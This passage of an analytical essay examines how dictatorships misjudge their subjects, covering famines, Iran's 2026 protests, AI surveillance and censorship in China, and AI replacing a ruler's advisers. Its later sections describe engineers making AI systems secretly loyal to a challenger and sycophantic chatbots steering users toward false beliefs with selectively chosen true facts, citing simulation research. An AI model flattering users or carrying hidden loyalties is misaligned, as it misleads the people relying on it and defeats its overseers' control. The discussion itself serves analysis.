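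He allowed the markets anyway, because the ration system had largely stopped working. Women traded household goods for maize, and factory workers sold scrap metal from idle machines. The government legalized many of these markets in 2003, then spent years trying to restrict them. In November 2009 it replaced the currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. Rice prices soared, and people complained openly. Within about three months the government let the markets reopen, and the premier reportedly apologized. South Korean media reported that a firing squad had shot Pak Nam-gi, the official in charge of the currency reform.

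During the famine the government had similarly blamed its agriculture secretary, whom it reportedly executed in 1997 as an American spy. It also presented hunger as a test of loyalty by calling the famine the "Arduous March", after a story about Kim's father leading guerrillas through the snow.

### Iran in January 2026

The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops because the rial had fallen to a record low. The protests spread across the country, and by 8 January crowds were calling for an end to the Islamic Republic. The government cut off the internet that day. *Unreported Atrocities*, a report by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026), says that between 8 and 9 p.m. the security forces received orders to shoot to kill. It found that the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia under their command, did most of the killing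 over the next two days.

No reliable count of the protesters exists, but the Associated Press has described the protests as among the largest and deadliest in the republic's history. The government put the dead at 3,117, while activists had counted at least 6,126 by 27 January, according to TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026). Three days later the Center for Human Rights in Iran reported 6,479 confirmed deaths and another 17,091 under review, which would total 23,570 if all were confirmed. The opposition broadcaster Iran International published the highest estimate, about 36,500. The internet shutdown kept foreign journalists from checking any of these figures.

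Officials blamed foreign enemies and described some of the dead as terrorists. The Center for Human Rights in Iran reports that officials forced some families to say their dead relatives had belonged to the Basij, which would inflate the count of government losses. By early February, state media had broadcast at least 331 forced confessions, according to activists cited in *1 month after Iran regime's deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts* (ABC News, via The Pulse of NH). The same activists counted over 51,500 arrests, while in September the police chief put the number at 6,000, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

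On 28 February an American and Israeli air strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his command compound in Tehran. Vatanka (2026), in *After Khamenei*, sees this as hubris, because the regime already knew that foreign intelligence services had penetrated its communications. Khamenei's error led to his death, but the regime had a successor within about a week. Clerics and security chiefs quickly rallied around his son Mojtaba, according to Al Majalla's *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic Republic*. A Business Standard commentary attributes the speed to years of planning for the loss of top leaders, and warns against taking it as proof of stability. In July DW (2026) reported that the new leader, disfigured in the strike that killed his father, had still not appeared in public.

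By late November the economy was far worse than when it had set off the protests. Official inflation was 88.7% in October, according to Ya Libnan's opinion article *Can Iran’s regime survive its economic crisis?* (2026). An American naval blockade had cut oil exports, and Tehran had scheduled power cuts three times a week. Yet the protests over wages were scattered and avoided politics, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026).

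One reason may be what Iranians learned about the security forces in January. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the forces are loyal and will always shoot, and an even chance that they are shaky and would refuse 90% of the time. The chance of a refusal is then

0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

Suppose people think the security forces are equally likely to be loyal or shaky. Loyal forces always shoot at protesters, while shaky forces shoot only one time in ten, so the chance of a refusal is 45%. If people will protest when this chance is above 40%, they protest. If the forces then shoot, people can be 91% sure that the forces are loyal (0.5/0.55), and the chance of a refusal next time falls to about 8%. The ruler may be more hated than ever, but people have less reason to think that marching will work. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police let 70,000 marchers pass, which gave people more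 reason to think it would.

War and exhaustion may also have kept people at home, and the arrests removed many who might have organized new protests. All of these explanations could be true even if the government did not understand its people. It could see the protests, as everyone could, and it had forces willing to shoot the protesters.

### Regimes born in revolution

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Levitsky and Way explain why some dictatorships survive shocks that would destroy others. They studied 20 regimes that came out of social revolutions, and describe the following sequence:

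1. Revolutionaries take power and attack powerful groups at home and abroad.
2. Those groups fight back, often in a civil war or an invasion.
3. Some of the new regimes are destroyed, as in Cambodia and Afghanistan.
4. The survivors come out with a united elite, a strong and loyal security force, and few rivals, because the old army, church or landowners have lost their power.

These strengths protect the regime against the splits, coups and mass protests that bring down most dictatorships. In Iran, for example, clerics took power in 1979, Iraq invaded in 1980, and eight years of war turned the Revolutionary Guards into a large army loyal to the regime.

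The theory fits some parts of the three cases better than others.

| | China after 1961 | North Korea, 1990s | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling elite | Shared responsibility for the Leap | Little known; reports of one army plot | Rallied around a new leader within days |
| Security forces | Obeyed, though soldiers' families were starving | Had first claim on food | Killed thousands of protesters |
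| Victims | Starving villagers | Starving people, many in the remote northeast | Active protesters in towns across the country |
| Official culprits | Local officials, weather, the Soviet Union | Agriculture secretary, floods | Foreign enemies, "terrorists" |
| Change of policy | Smaller communes, lower procurement | Food aid, toleration of markets | No comparable change |

The clearest similarity between the cases is that the regimes' forces obeyed them. Romania's army withdrew to its barracks in Timişoara after the security forces had killed more than 70 people, whereas Iran's forces killed thousands and kept obeying orders. The famines caused no revolt partly because their victims were weak and scattered, but Iran's protesters were neither. Iran's leaders also didn't need to change policy to survive the year.

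North Korea doesn't meet the definition of a revolutionary regime, because Soviet occupiers installed its government. But it fought a devastating war from 1950 to 1953, which may have had the same effect on its elite and army as a revolution. That would suggest war matters more than revolution. China partly fits the theory. No general moved against Mao after the famine, but he purged much of the elite five years later, so he didn't regard it as united.

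Regimes that survive a war may also tend to have loyal armies because the war destroyed regimes without them. Suppose that 10 of 20 new regimes have loyal armies from the start, and that war destroys eight of the other 10. Ten of the 12 survivors (83%) then have loyal armies, although the war made nobody more loyal. To tell whether war increased loyalty or only eliminated regimes that lacked it, a researcher would need to measure loyalty before the fighting started.

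Democracy Paradox (2022) stresses another of Levitsky and Way's claims, that revolutionary regimes are both unusually reckless and unusually durable, and that the two traits are connected. If so, the regimes that cause the worst disasters are often the ones best able to survive them, which would hide how much errors reduce a regime's chances of survival.

### How often rulers' mistakes lead to democracy

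*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) is the most thorough attempt to count rulers' fatal mistakes. Treisman used eight definitions of democratization to identify 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015, then dropped 46 in which he could find no real reform. He summarized each of the remaining 270 from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables, and rated how likely it was that a mistake by the rulers had contributed, on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

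He defines a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler worse prospects, judged by the true odds, than another the ruler could have made, so losing a sensible gamble doesn't count. On average across the eight definitions, mistakes probably or very probably contributed to 74% of the episodes (range 67 to 85%). Rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23%, and in the other 3% they fell without an obvious mistake.

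The commonest mistakes are in the table. The shares overlap, because half of the episodes involved two or more mistakes.

| Mistake | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Violence that provoked more opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% |
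| Alienating or dividing civilian supporters in the elite | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that would have weakened the opposition | 13% |
| Failing to use repression that would have worked | 12% |

Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he was sure Britain would not fight. Defeat forced him out, and his successor saw no alternative to handing power to civilians. Treisman also calls it reckless of Ceauşescu to broadcast his last rally live.

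These judgements depend on hindsight, though Treisman tried to limit it. A research assistant who coded 14 of the episodes without seeing his answers found mistakes in 12, as he had, but both knew that the regimes had fallen. Iran's government survived, so the shootings look like repression that worked. If it had collapsed in January, a historian would probably list them as violence that provoked more opposition.

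The 74% figure also doesn't measure how likely a mistake is to be fatal to a regime, because, as Treisman points out, he studied only countries that democratized. If 74 of 100 democratizations followed a serious mistake, and dictators made 500 such mistakes in the same period, about 15% were fatal. If they made 5,000, about 1.5% were. To estimate the risk, someone would have to study surviving dictatorships just as carefully and count the mistakes their rulers got away with, including the Great Leap Forward.

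Misinformation didn't cause all of these mistakes, either. Treisman distinguishes mistakes of information, when a ruler reasons well from false beliefs, from mistakes of calculation, when he knows the facts and still chooses badly. But his ten categories describe what rulers did, so his count doesn't show how many were misinformed.

### How dictatorships end

Most dictatorships that fall don't become democracies, so Treisman's count leaves out most failures. Geddes, Wright and Frantz followed 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists killed Anwar Sadat in 1981, because an officer from his inner circle replaced him.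 In Iran, a different group took over after the shah fled in 1979, so one dictatorship ended and another began.

When a dictator lost power, the regime survived about 55% of the time. More than half of the regimes that did fall were replaced by another dictatorship, so at most about 22% of leadership changes led to democracy. Counting only democratizations as regime breakdowns would make dictatorships seem to last about twice as long as they do.

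Insiders bring down more dictators than ordinary people do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68% of them and popular uprisings 11%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the balance has since moved towards revolts, partly because there are fewer military governments to suffer coups.

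These figures help explain why a famine can kill millions without threatening a ruler. Farmers in Xinyang or North Hamgyong, in North Korea's northeast, could not stage a coup, and those who could stage one still had food. A ruler with accurate information about his generals can remain ignorant of almost everything else for a long time. The figures also suggest that a disaster is more dangerous to a ruler when it reaches soldiers' pay, as it did in Syria before Assad fell.

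### When errors accumulate

A ruler's errors grow only until something stops them. Suppose false reports widen the gap between what he believes and the truth by 4 points a year, and his regime falls if the gap reaches 40. If a disaster makes him notice the gap at 25 and he cuts it to 5, the gap takes five years to reach 25 again, and he can repeat the cycle indefinitely. If he punishes messengers so harshly that he would notice nothing until the gap reached 45, the regime falls first. Repression therefore endangers a regime most when it hides an error until the regime can no longer survive it.

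In China, deaths and grain shortages forced a correction after about three years. North Korea's leaders reversed their 2009 currency reform after about three months. Market prices may explain the difference, because traders raised the price of rice immediately and no official could delay the news.

Correcting an error can also be risky. In about 10% of Treisman's episodes, rulers made concessions that strengthened their opponents, and he counts Gorbachev among these rulers. The Chinese Communist Party's retreat in 1961 was safer because it changed how people farmed without letting them criticize the party.

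China's correction was also incomplete, because the grain policy changed but contradicting Mao remained as dangerous as before. In 1962 the party cleared many of the lower officials it had punished after Lushan, but Mao refused to clear Peng. Senior officials could see that being right about the famine had not helped Peng, and few of them openly resisted Mao when he began the Cultural Revolution in 1966.

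A change of leader can correct errors that the old leader would never have admitted. Within a decade of Mao's death the party had abolished the communes and returned farming to households, as Anhui had tried to do in 1961. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler gets worse advice after he first executes a rival, so a successor may also get better advice if he starts with a clean record. But a new leader doesn't always bring new policies. Security officials and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the generation now in charge of Iran is more entrenched and hard-line than the last.

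In Iran the crackdown stopped the protests but not the economic decline behind them. Iranian forces killed at least several hundred protesters in 2019 and about 550 in 2022. In 2026 around 3,000 people died, even by the government's count. The problem seems to grow each time the government suppresses it, though three episodes are too few to establish a trend. The regime's survival still depends on whether the Guards will shoot again. They obeyed in January, but that is only partial evidence of what they would do after another year of inflation.

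## China's AI surveillance: does it show rulers what people think?

The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine of 1959–61 while relying on officials and informers to tell it what people were doing. It now also has hundreds of millions of cameras and software that scans what people post online. These tools are good at finding a particular person, but they are less obviously useful for estimating how many people dislike the party or predicting what those people would do in a crisis.

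### What China has deployed

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, or one for every two citizens. The political scientist Rory Truex gives a figure of 400 million in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with two specialists on Chinese censorship. For about fifteen years the government has been linking the systems that cities bought from different firms. Two regional networks, around Beijing and Shanghai, now cover some 283 million people.

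Police can use language models to search footage from these cameras by description, such as a person in a green hoodie. In 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, starting in Yichang and Wuyishan. Hangzhou has a humanoid police robot, but robots are only allowed to report suspicious behaviour, not arrest anyone. Weber takes many of these details from Chinese press reports, which are more reliable about what officials have bought than about how well it works.

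Censorship, which people did by hand in the early 2010s, is now partly automatic. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin scan text, photos and videos as people post them, and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. A WeChat user then joked about immortality in a private message to a colleague. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it.

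*AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) tested a censorship system that a large Chinese internet company sells. Its decisions often differed from those of human censors, but it was good at sorting information and building profiles of users. A leaked dataset that TechCrunch examined in 2025 suggests that someone was preparing a language model to find sensitive posts.

Chinese chatbots censor themselves too. Jennifer Pan, a specialist whom Truex interviewed, asked DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When its answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices.

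The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in an interview with Cheung (2024) that the party's control depends more on its human networks than on facial recognition. Much of what these networks do is what he calls preventive repression, which means acting against people before they do anything.

### Identifying a person and predicting a crowd

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) concludes that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but is far less reliable at picking out "risky" people from millions of ordinary citizens. When a computer matches a face to a wanted man's photograph, police can check the match by stopping the person and looking at his identity card. They have no similar way to check a prediction that a student who has never protested might join a march if her friends did.

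In 2024, students in Zhengzhou, Henan province, took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night to eat dumplings in Kaifeng. Officials watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but were still surprised when tens of thousands of students joined in and blocked the highway. They abruptly banned the rides in November. The cameras showed how many students were cycling each night, but not how many would want to come once the rides were famous.

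### Evidence that surveillance strengthens control

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

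Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduces protest, because weather affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, since places with more unrest bought more of it. Suppose good weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in prefectures with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in prefectures with a lot. The technology has then apparently prevented three of the four extra protests. They found a pattern of this kind.

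However, the records of unrest come from a database of news reports. If a prefecture that buys cameras also gets better at keeping protests out of the news, the data will exaggerate how much the cameras reduce unrest.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues that surveillance leads governments to spend less on benefits and more on repression. Suppose 20 of a county's 10,000 residents would organize a protest, and nobody knows which 20. The government can keep the county quiet by giving every resident benefits worth 100 yuan, which costs 1 million yuan. If surveillance identifies the 20, the government can stop paying the benefits and arrest those people instead, at 20,000 yuan each, or 400,000 yuan in total.

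Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties after they installed digital surveillance with changes in other counties over the same period. Counties that installed it spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This is good evidence that officials thought they had better information about individuals. It doesn't show that they were right, since we can't tell from arrest figures how many of those arrested were planning anything. Cutting the benefits also gives the other 9,980 residents a reason to resent the government.

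Studies disagree about whether surveillance reduces protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, suggests that this is because researchers have treated different technologies as one. Visible cameras make people behave differently where they might be seen, whereas algorithms help police to identify people and intervene. As its title indicates, the paper argues that the algorithms work better.

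A ruler can benefit from both effects and still face the dictator's dilemma, because he can't tell from a count of protests whether people are content or afraid.

### Training a censor on silence

Engineers train a censorship filter on posts already labelled as sensitive or harmless, and it learns which combinations of words go with each label. Suppose 10,000 in a million posts criticize the leadership. If repression increases until only 100 in a million do, the filter has a hundredth as many examples of criticism to learn from, and the remaining critics may be writing in code. In a crisis, thousands of people may then write posts unlike almost any the filter was trained on.

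Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes Yang's experiment, which used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's model for scoring the political sensitivity of posts. Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, and that its accuracy fell most during political crises.

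Giving the censor's model more posts from Chinese platforms barely improved it. Ten times as many posts would raise the number of critical examples from 100 to 1,000, but they would all come from the few people who still dared to write them. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it much more, because those people could say what users in China could not. Law points out that people in China use different slang and coded language from people abroad, so foreign posts can only partly make up for the criticism missing from Chinese platforms.

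Newer language models probably have less trouble recognizing criticism than the filters Yang studied. Developers train them on huge collections of text, which can include uncensored Chinese writing from Taiwan and elsewhere, and the models can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. Yang's finding about Twitter suggests that the uncensored text should help. He still argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changing the algorithms, adding computing power or collecting more data isn't enough to solve the problem. His argument is more convincing for measuring opinion than for censorship, because even a model good enough to recognize coded insults can't read complaints that people decide not to write.

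A reader replying to Farrell objected that a crisis may not reveal everyone's real opinions either. Kuran's theory supports the objection. Once a protest looks likely to win, people who liked the old government also have a reason to hide their views, so a ruler who had overlooked hidden opposition before the protest could then overestimate it.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) had already argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make dictators' mistakes worse. They expected officials to keep falsifying figures that affected their careers, and software trained on those figures to repeat the errors. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thought AI might turn a dictatorship's habit of gathering all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage.

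They also warned of self-reinforcing biases. Suppose two districts are equally discontented, but the police send 60 of their 100 officers to the first and 40 to the second. If each officer reports one troublemaker a week, the records show 60 in the first district and 40 in the second. Software that assigns officers according to these records will keep sending 60 to the first, and each week's reports will seem to confirm its choice. This can also happen in a democracy, but journalists and courts there have a better chance of exposing it. Farrell later said that the essay's bold claims were really about what was plausible. Yang's experiment supports the essay's point about training data but did not test whether the errors grow.

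### Ten threats in a million

Anastasopoulos and Lian make a different argument, which would apply even if nobody hid anything. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which police take notice. Lowering that threshold makes the system flag more innocent people (false positives), while raising it makes the system miss more real threats (false negatives). They call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it.

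Their example is a population of a million with ten real threats. If the system is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocent people, it flags all or nearly all of the ten, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand people it flags is a threat.

Checking each of them for an hour would take 10,000 hours, or about five officers working for a year. That is manageable if police do it once. If they ran the system daily and it flagged different innocent people each time, they would need more than 1,800 officers. China has about two million police, or roughly 1,400 per million people, so the checks would take more than all the officers serving a population of one million.

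More processing power can change this arithmetic, contrary to what Anastasopoulos and Lian say, because it can lower the error rate even though the number of threats stays the same. If the system flags only 0.01% of innocent people instead of 1%, false positives fall from 10,000 to about 100. Police in a city of a million could easily watch the 110 people flagged, even if 100 of them were harmless.

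The ruler might achieve much of this just by raising the threshold. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with the two curves far enough apart to produce the original 99% accuracy.

| Innocent people flagged, per million | Share of innocent people flagged | Real threats caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 8.2 |
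| 10 | 0.001% | 6.5 |

Each reduction in false positives still lets more threats through, but the dilemma is much milder than the original example suggests. A system that separated the two groups more clearly could flag 100 innocent people and still catch 9.9 of the ten threats. Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves, particularly for unusual people, who are the ones that matter here.

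A regime would also struggle to measure its system's accuracy. Developers can train and test a face-matching program on millions of photographs of people whose identity is certain, but nobody has a list of citizens who would have rebelled. If police detain a woman because of her score, they never learn what she would have done, and if they force her to confess, the records will count her as a correct prediction. The ruler might see the same reports whether the software's false-positive rate was 0.01% or 5%.

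Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons why the dilemma will last. People change their behaviour when they learn what the system looks for, so older data become a poor guide. Officials also distort the data entering the system. Those told to keep things calm suppress alerts, while those told to be vigilant inflate them. The firms that sell the software, meanwhile, exaggerate its reliability. Faster computers don't fix either problem, though better AI might adapt to new slang more quickly than people can invent it.

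The dilemma also matters less to a ruler who doesn't mind punishing the innocent. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials already tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. Molly Roberts, the other specialist he interviewed, said that greater accuracy might strengthen surveillance by reducing the backlash, presumably because it would target fewer ordinary people.

Even a system that found all ten threats would not have predicted the crowds in Leipzig, because it would have correctly rated most of the marchers harmless until that autumn.

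### The Health Code

During the Covid pandemic, Chinese people carried a code on their phones that was green, yellow or red. A green code let them travel and enter public places, while a red one could confine them to their homes. Local governments ran the system with help from technology companies such as Alibaba. In March 2020 a Chinese news site reported that errors in phone location data had sent people into quarantine. People with a wrong red code often got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

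In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' accounts. Depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, but in June many found that their Covid health codes had turned red, although they had not been near an infection. The city's own investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and the city punished five of those responsible. The system worked very well for stopping particular people, but it only delayed the protest. In July depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes attacked them.

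The misuse also made the data less reliable. In Zhengzhou, a red code could now mean that someone was an infection risk or a bank customer whom officials found inconvenient, and a health official in Beijing who looked only at the numbers could not tell which. Pollution monitors had kept officials from typing in better figures, but the Health Code let them change a person's status manually.

Public anger at the lockdowns grew during 2022. On 13 October a man hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling for freedom and for Xi's removal. On 24 November a fire in a locked-down area of Ürümqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Thousands of people then protested in Shanghai and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. These were probably the largest anti-government protests since 1989.

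On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. Police meanwhile detained or pressured some protesters, and censors suppressed discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", meaning that a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens it.

The Health Code is a weak example of their dilemma. Most people under lockdown were there because the government had deliberately confined whole districts, including healthy people, not because an algorithm had mistaken them for a threat. Even a perfectly accurate code would not have made that policy popular. Pan thinks people protested because the lockdowns affected the daily lives of so much of the population. She doesn't expect the same reaction if errors affect only a few people.

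The government didn't need AI to know that people were unhappy, because residents of Shanghai had shouted from their windows during the lockdown that spring. On 11 November, before the fire in Ürümqi, the government had already eased some of its rules, and by late November infections were rising despite the remaining restrictions. The protests may have sped up a change that the economy and the virus were forcing anyway. The authorities apparently did not foresee that the fire would bring people onto the streets of Shanghai. Cameras were more useful to them afterwards, when the police were identifying protesters.

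### Purchases, movements and private messages

People choose their words carefully in public, but they still have to shop, travel and talk to their friends. If they don't censor themselves while doing so, a government could use records of these activities to learn what they won't say in public. Weber reports that Chinese leaders value camera data partly because local officials have had no chance to alter it.

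A purchase is often hard to interpret. Someone who buys 20 kilograms of rice may expect a lockdown, or may have found it on sale. Someone who buys a train ticket to Beijing may plan to petition the government or visit family. Records from millions of people are more useful, because the private reasons partly cancel out. If households across a province start hoarding food and moving their savings abroad, the government can reasonably conclude that they have lost confidence in something. It still has to work out whether they blame the central government, the provincial leaders or something outside politics, such as the weather.

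Some people also change what they do. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention those who leave their phones at home. In Iran, street cameras did not stop women from going without the compulsory headscarf or prevent the uprising of January 2026. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found that a police system flagged people whose phones went offline or who used unusual amounts of electricity. Such flagging makes evasion harder, but a broken phone or an electric heater can also put an innocent person under suspicion.

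Digital surveillance may affect most people's behaviour less over time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that they get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking them. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, surveyed college students in two regions of China and found that digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than in-person surveillance did. Someone who would never criticize the party in front of a neighbour he suspects of informing may forget that software scans his messages.

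A WeChat user is likely to remember that he is being watched when one of his messages disappears. When WeChat deleted the joke about immortality, it stopped the joke from spreading but also showed the people involved that their conversation was not private. A ruler who mainly wanted information would read everything, delete nothing and never arrest anyone for what they wrote. People would then speak more freely, but some would use that freedom to organize. The ruler therefore faces a version of the choice Lorentzen described for newspapers, except that he can read private messages without letting the rest of the public see them.

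If a ruler accepted that risk and people really did forget that he was listening, a language model could summarize a billion private conversations for him. He would then know far more about his subjects' complaints than Honecker or Ceauşescu ever did, but he still wouldn't know how many others would have to protest before each person joined. Platform records might help, since they can show who joined the rides to Kaifeng on the first night and who waited until ten friends had gone. But the cyclists risked a night's sleep, not prison, so their behaviour may not show when they would join a protest. A student who got on a bicycle after two friends did might want to see 10,000 strangers in the street before she joined a protest.

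## AI in place of advisers, officials and soldiers

A ruler with good surveillance still needs advisers to interpret the information it collects, officials to act on it and soldiers to use force. AI far more capable than today's might do all three jobs. No government has replaced its staff in this way, so most claims about the effects are extrapolated from current software, simulations and how human subordinates have behaved.

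Some governments say they intend to try replacing officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that Russia's digital development minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials. This year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would handle half of federal government operations within two years.

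### An adviser with no career

In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able adviser betrays the ruler because a successor may reward him. An AI has no career or bank account, so the successor has nothing to offer it, and the ruler no longer has to choose between an able adviser and a safe one. In the example used for Putin, the ruler fell in 21.9% of challenges with the able adviser and 12.9% with the dull one. With an equally able adviser who never lied, he would fall only in the 3% of challenges where the adviser missed the danger.

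But the engineers who build and maintain the AI do have careers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that they could make a system secretly loyal to somebody else, and that an entire AI workforce could be derived from a few compromised systems. Gunitsky and his co-author, Bruce Schneier, call such engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. During the Prigozhin mutiny, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky suggests that in a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay alerts to the ruler by a few hours.

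Nobody has yet reported a case like this. The nearest evidence comes from Russia, which exempted IT specialists from conscription and subsidized their mortgages after they began leaving in 2022, presumably because it could not easily replace them. But Russia also needed programmers for banks and factories, so this is weak evidence that Putin feared or depended on the few who ran his surveillance.

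### How flattery misleads a careful ruler

An adviser with no wish to betray the ruler may still tell him what he wants to hear. Chatbots often do this, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. A ruler's AI would learn from his own ratings or those of staff who feared him.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what a flattering chatbot does to a perfectly rational user. The user is trying to decide between two possibilities. Each round of conversation has four steps:

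1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of something, she states it 70% of the time and the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts that bear on the question.
3. It tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one picks whichever best supports what she just said.
4. She changes her mind by exactly as much as the fact would justify if the chatbot had picked it at random.

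Suppose a ruler wants to know whether a neighbouring country would resist an invasion. It would, and 60% of true intelligence reports point that way. The ruler starts out undecided. Each report that points to resistance multiplies his estimate of the odds of resistance by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report that points the other way divides it by 1.5. An impartial adviser shows him more reports that point to resistance than reports that point the other way, so he almost always learns the truth.

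Suppose the ruler's adviser flatters him but never invents anything. If the ruler says that the neighbour will surrender, the adviser can find a real report to support him unless both reports point to resistance, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The ruler therefore hears support for his mistake 64% of the time instead of 40%. If he says that the neighbour will fight, he hears support for that 84% of the time.

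The ruler's early opinions now matter a great deal. If he is b sure of the mistake, the chance that the next report points to the truth is

0.36b + 0.84(1 − b),

which falls below one half once b passes about 71%. From then on, he is more likely than not to hear something that makes him surer of the mistake. About 15% of such rulers would eventually become 99% sure that the neighbour won't fight, compared with fewer than 1% of those with an impartial adviser. All of them would have heard only true reports.

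Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. When the chatbot flattered every time and could invent facts, half of the users became 99% sure of something false. Even flattery in one reply out of ten raised the share of such users clearly above the share with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite tests of leading models that found flattery in 50 to 70% of replies.

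In another set of simulations, users were warned that the chatbot might flatter them and tried to work out how often it did. The warning helped, but not completely. Users easily detected heavy flattery, so they stopped trusting the chatbot and stayed undecided, much like Xenophon's Hiero with his courtiers. Milder flattery still misled some of them. Warned users were also more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

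These results come from a computer model whose simulated users have only one source of information. Chandra and colleagues suggest only that the approach might extend to the "yes-men" around powerful people. A real ruler could protect himself by asking a question without giving his own opinion, or by having two copies of the AI argue opposite sides. But if the system had already processed his speeches, leaving his opinion out of the question would not hide it. He might also trust the system more than a courtier, because it has nothing to gain from pleasing him.

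### An adviser trained on official doctrine

A government can also build its own beliefs into AI. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that Russia wants its language models to reflect "traditional values" such as patriotism and service to the fatherland. Chinese law requires models for the domestic market to censor political subjects.

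There is little evidence of how much this harms a model's advice. Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese models do very well at most tasks, because most have nothing to do with politics. Molly Roberts said DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and had got others wrong. Neither was describing advice to a ruler, whose most important questions are nearly all political.

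Suppose developers had trained an AI to treat Putin's 2021 essay on Ukraine as fact. If asked how Ukrainians would react to an invasion, it might have assumed that they shared a civilization with Russians and produced something like the ten-day plan. It would have given the same answer whether Putin was confident or doubtful, whereas a flattering AI would have changed its answer to suit him.

Officials who consult the same AI may all get the same wrong answer. If three human advisers are each wrong 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three are wrong together only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the army, the foreign ministry and the security service all use one model with the same error rate, they may all be wrong together 20% of the time, and the ruler may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

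A ruler could keep a private version of the AI without the official doctrine, just as Chinese leaders read internal reports that the public never sees. Pan points out that many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, including by removing some of their political limits. But the ruler may believe the doctrine himself. Stalin responded to an unwelcome census by arresting the people who ran it. A ruler who disliked his AI's answers could have it retrained, which is quicker than arresting people and attracts less attention.

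### Replacing the officials

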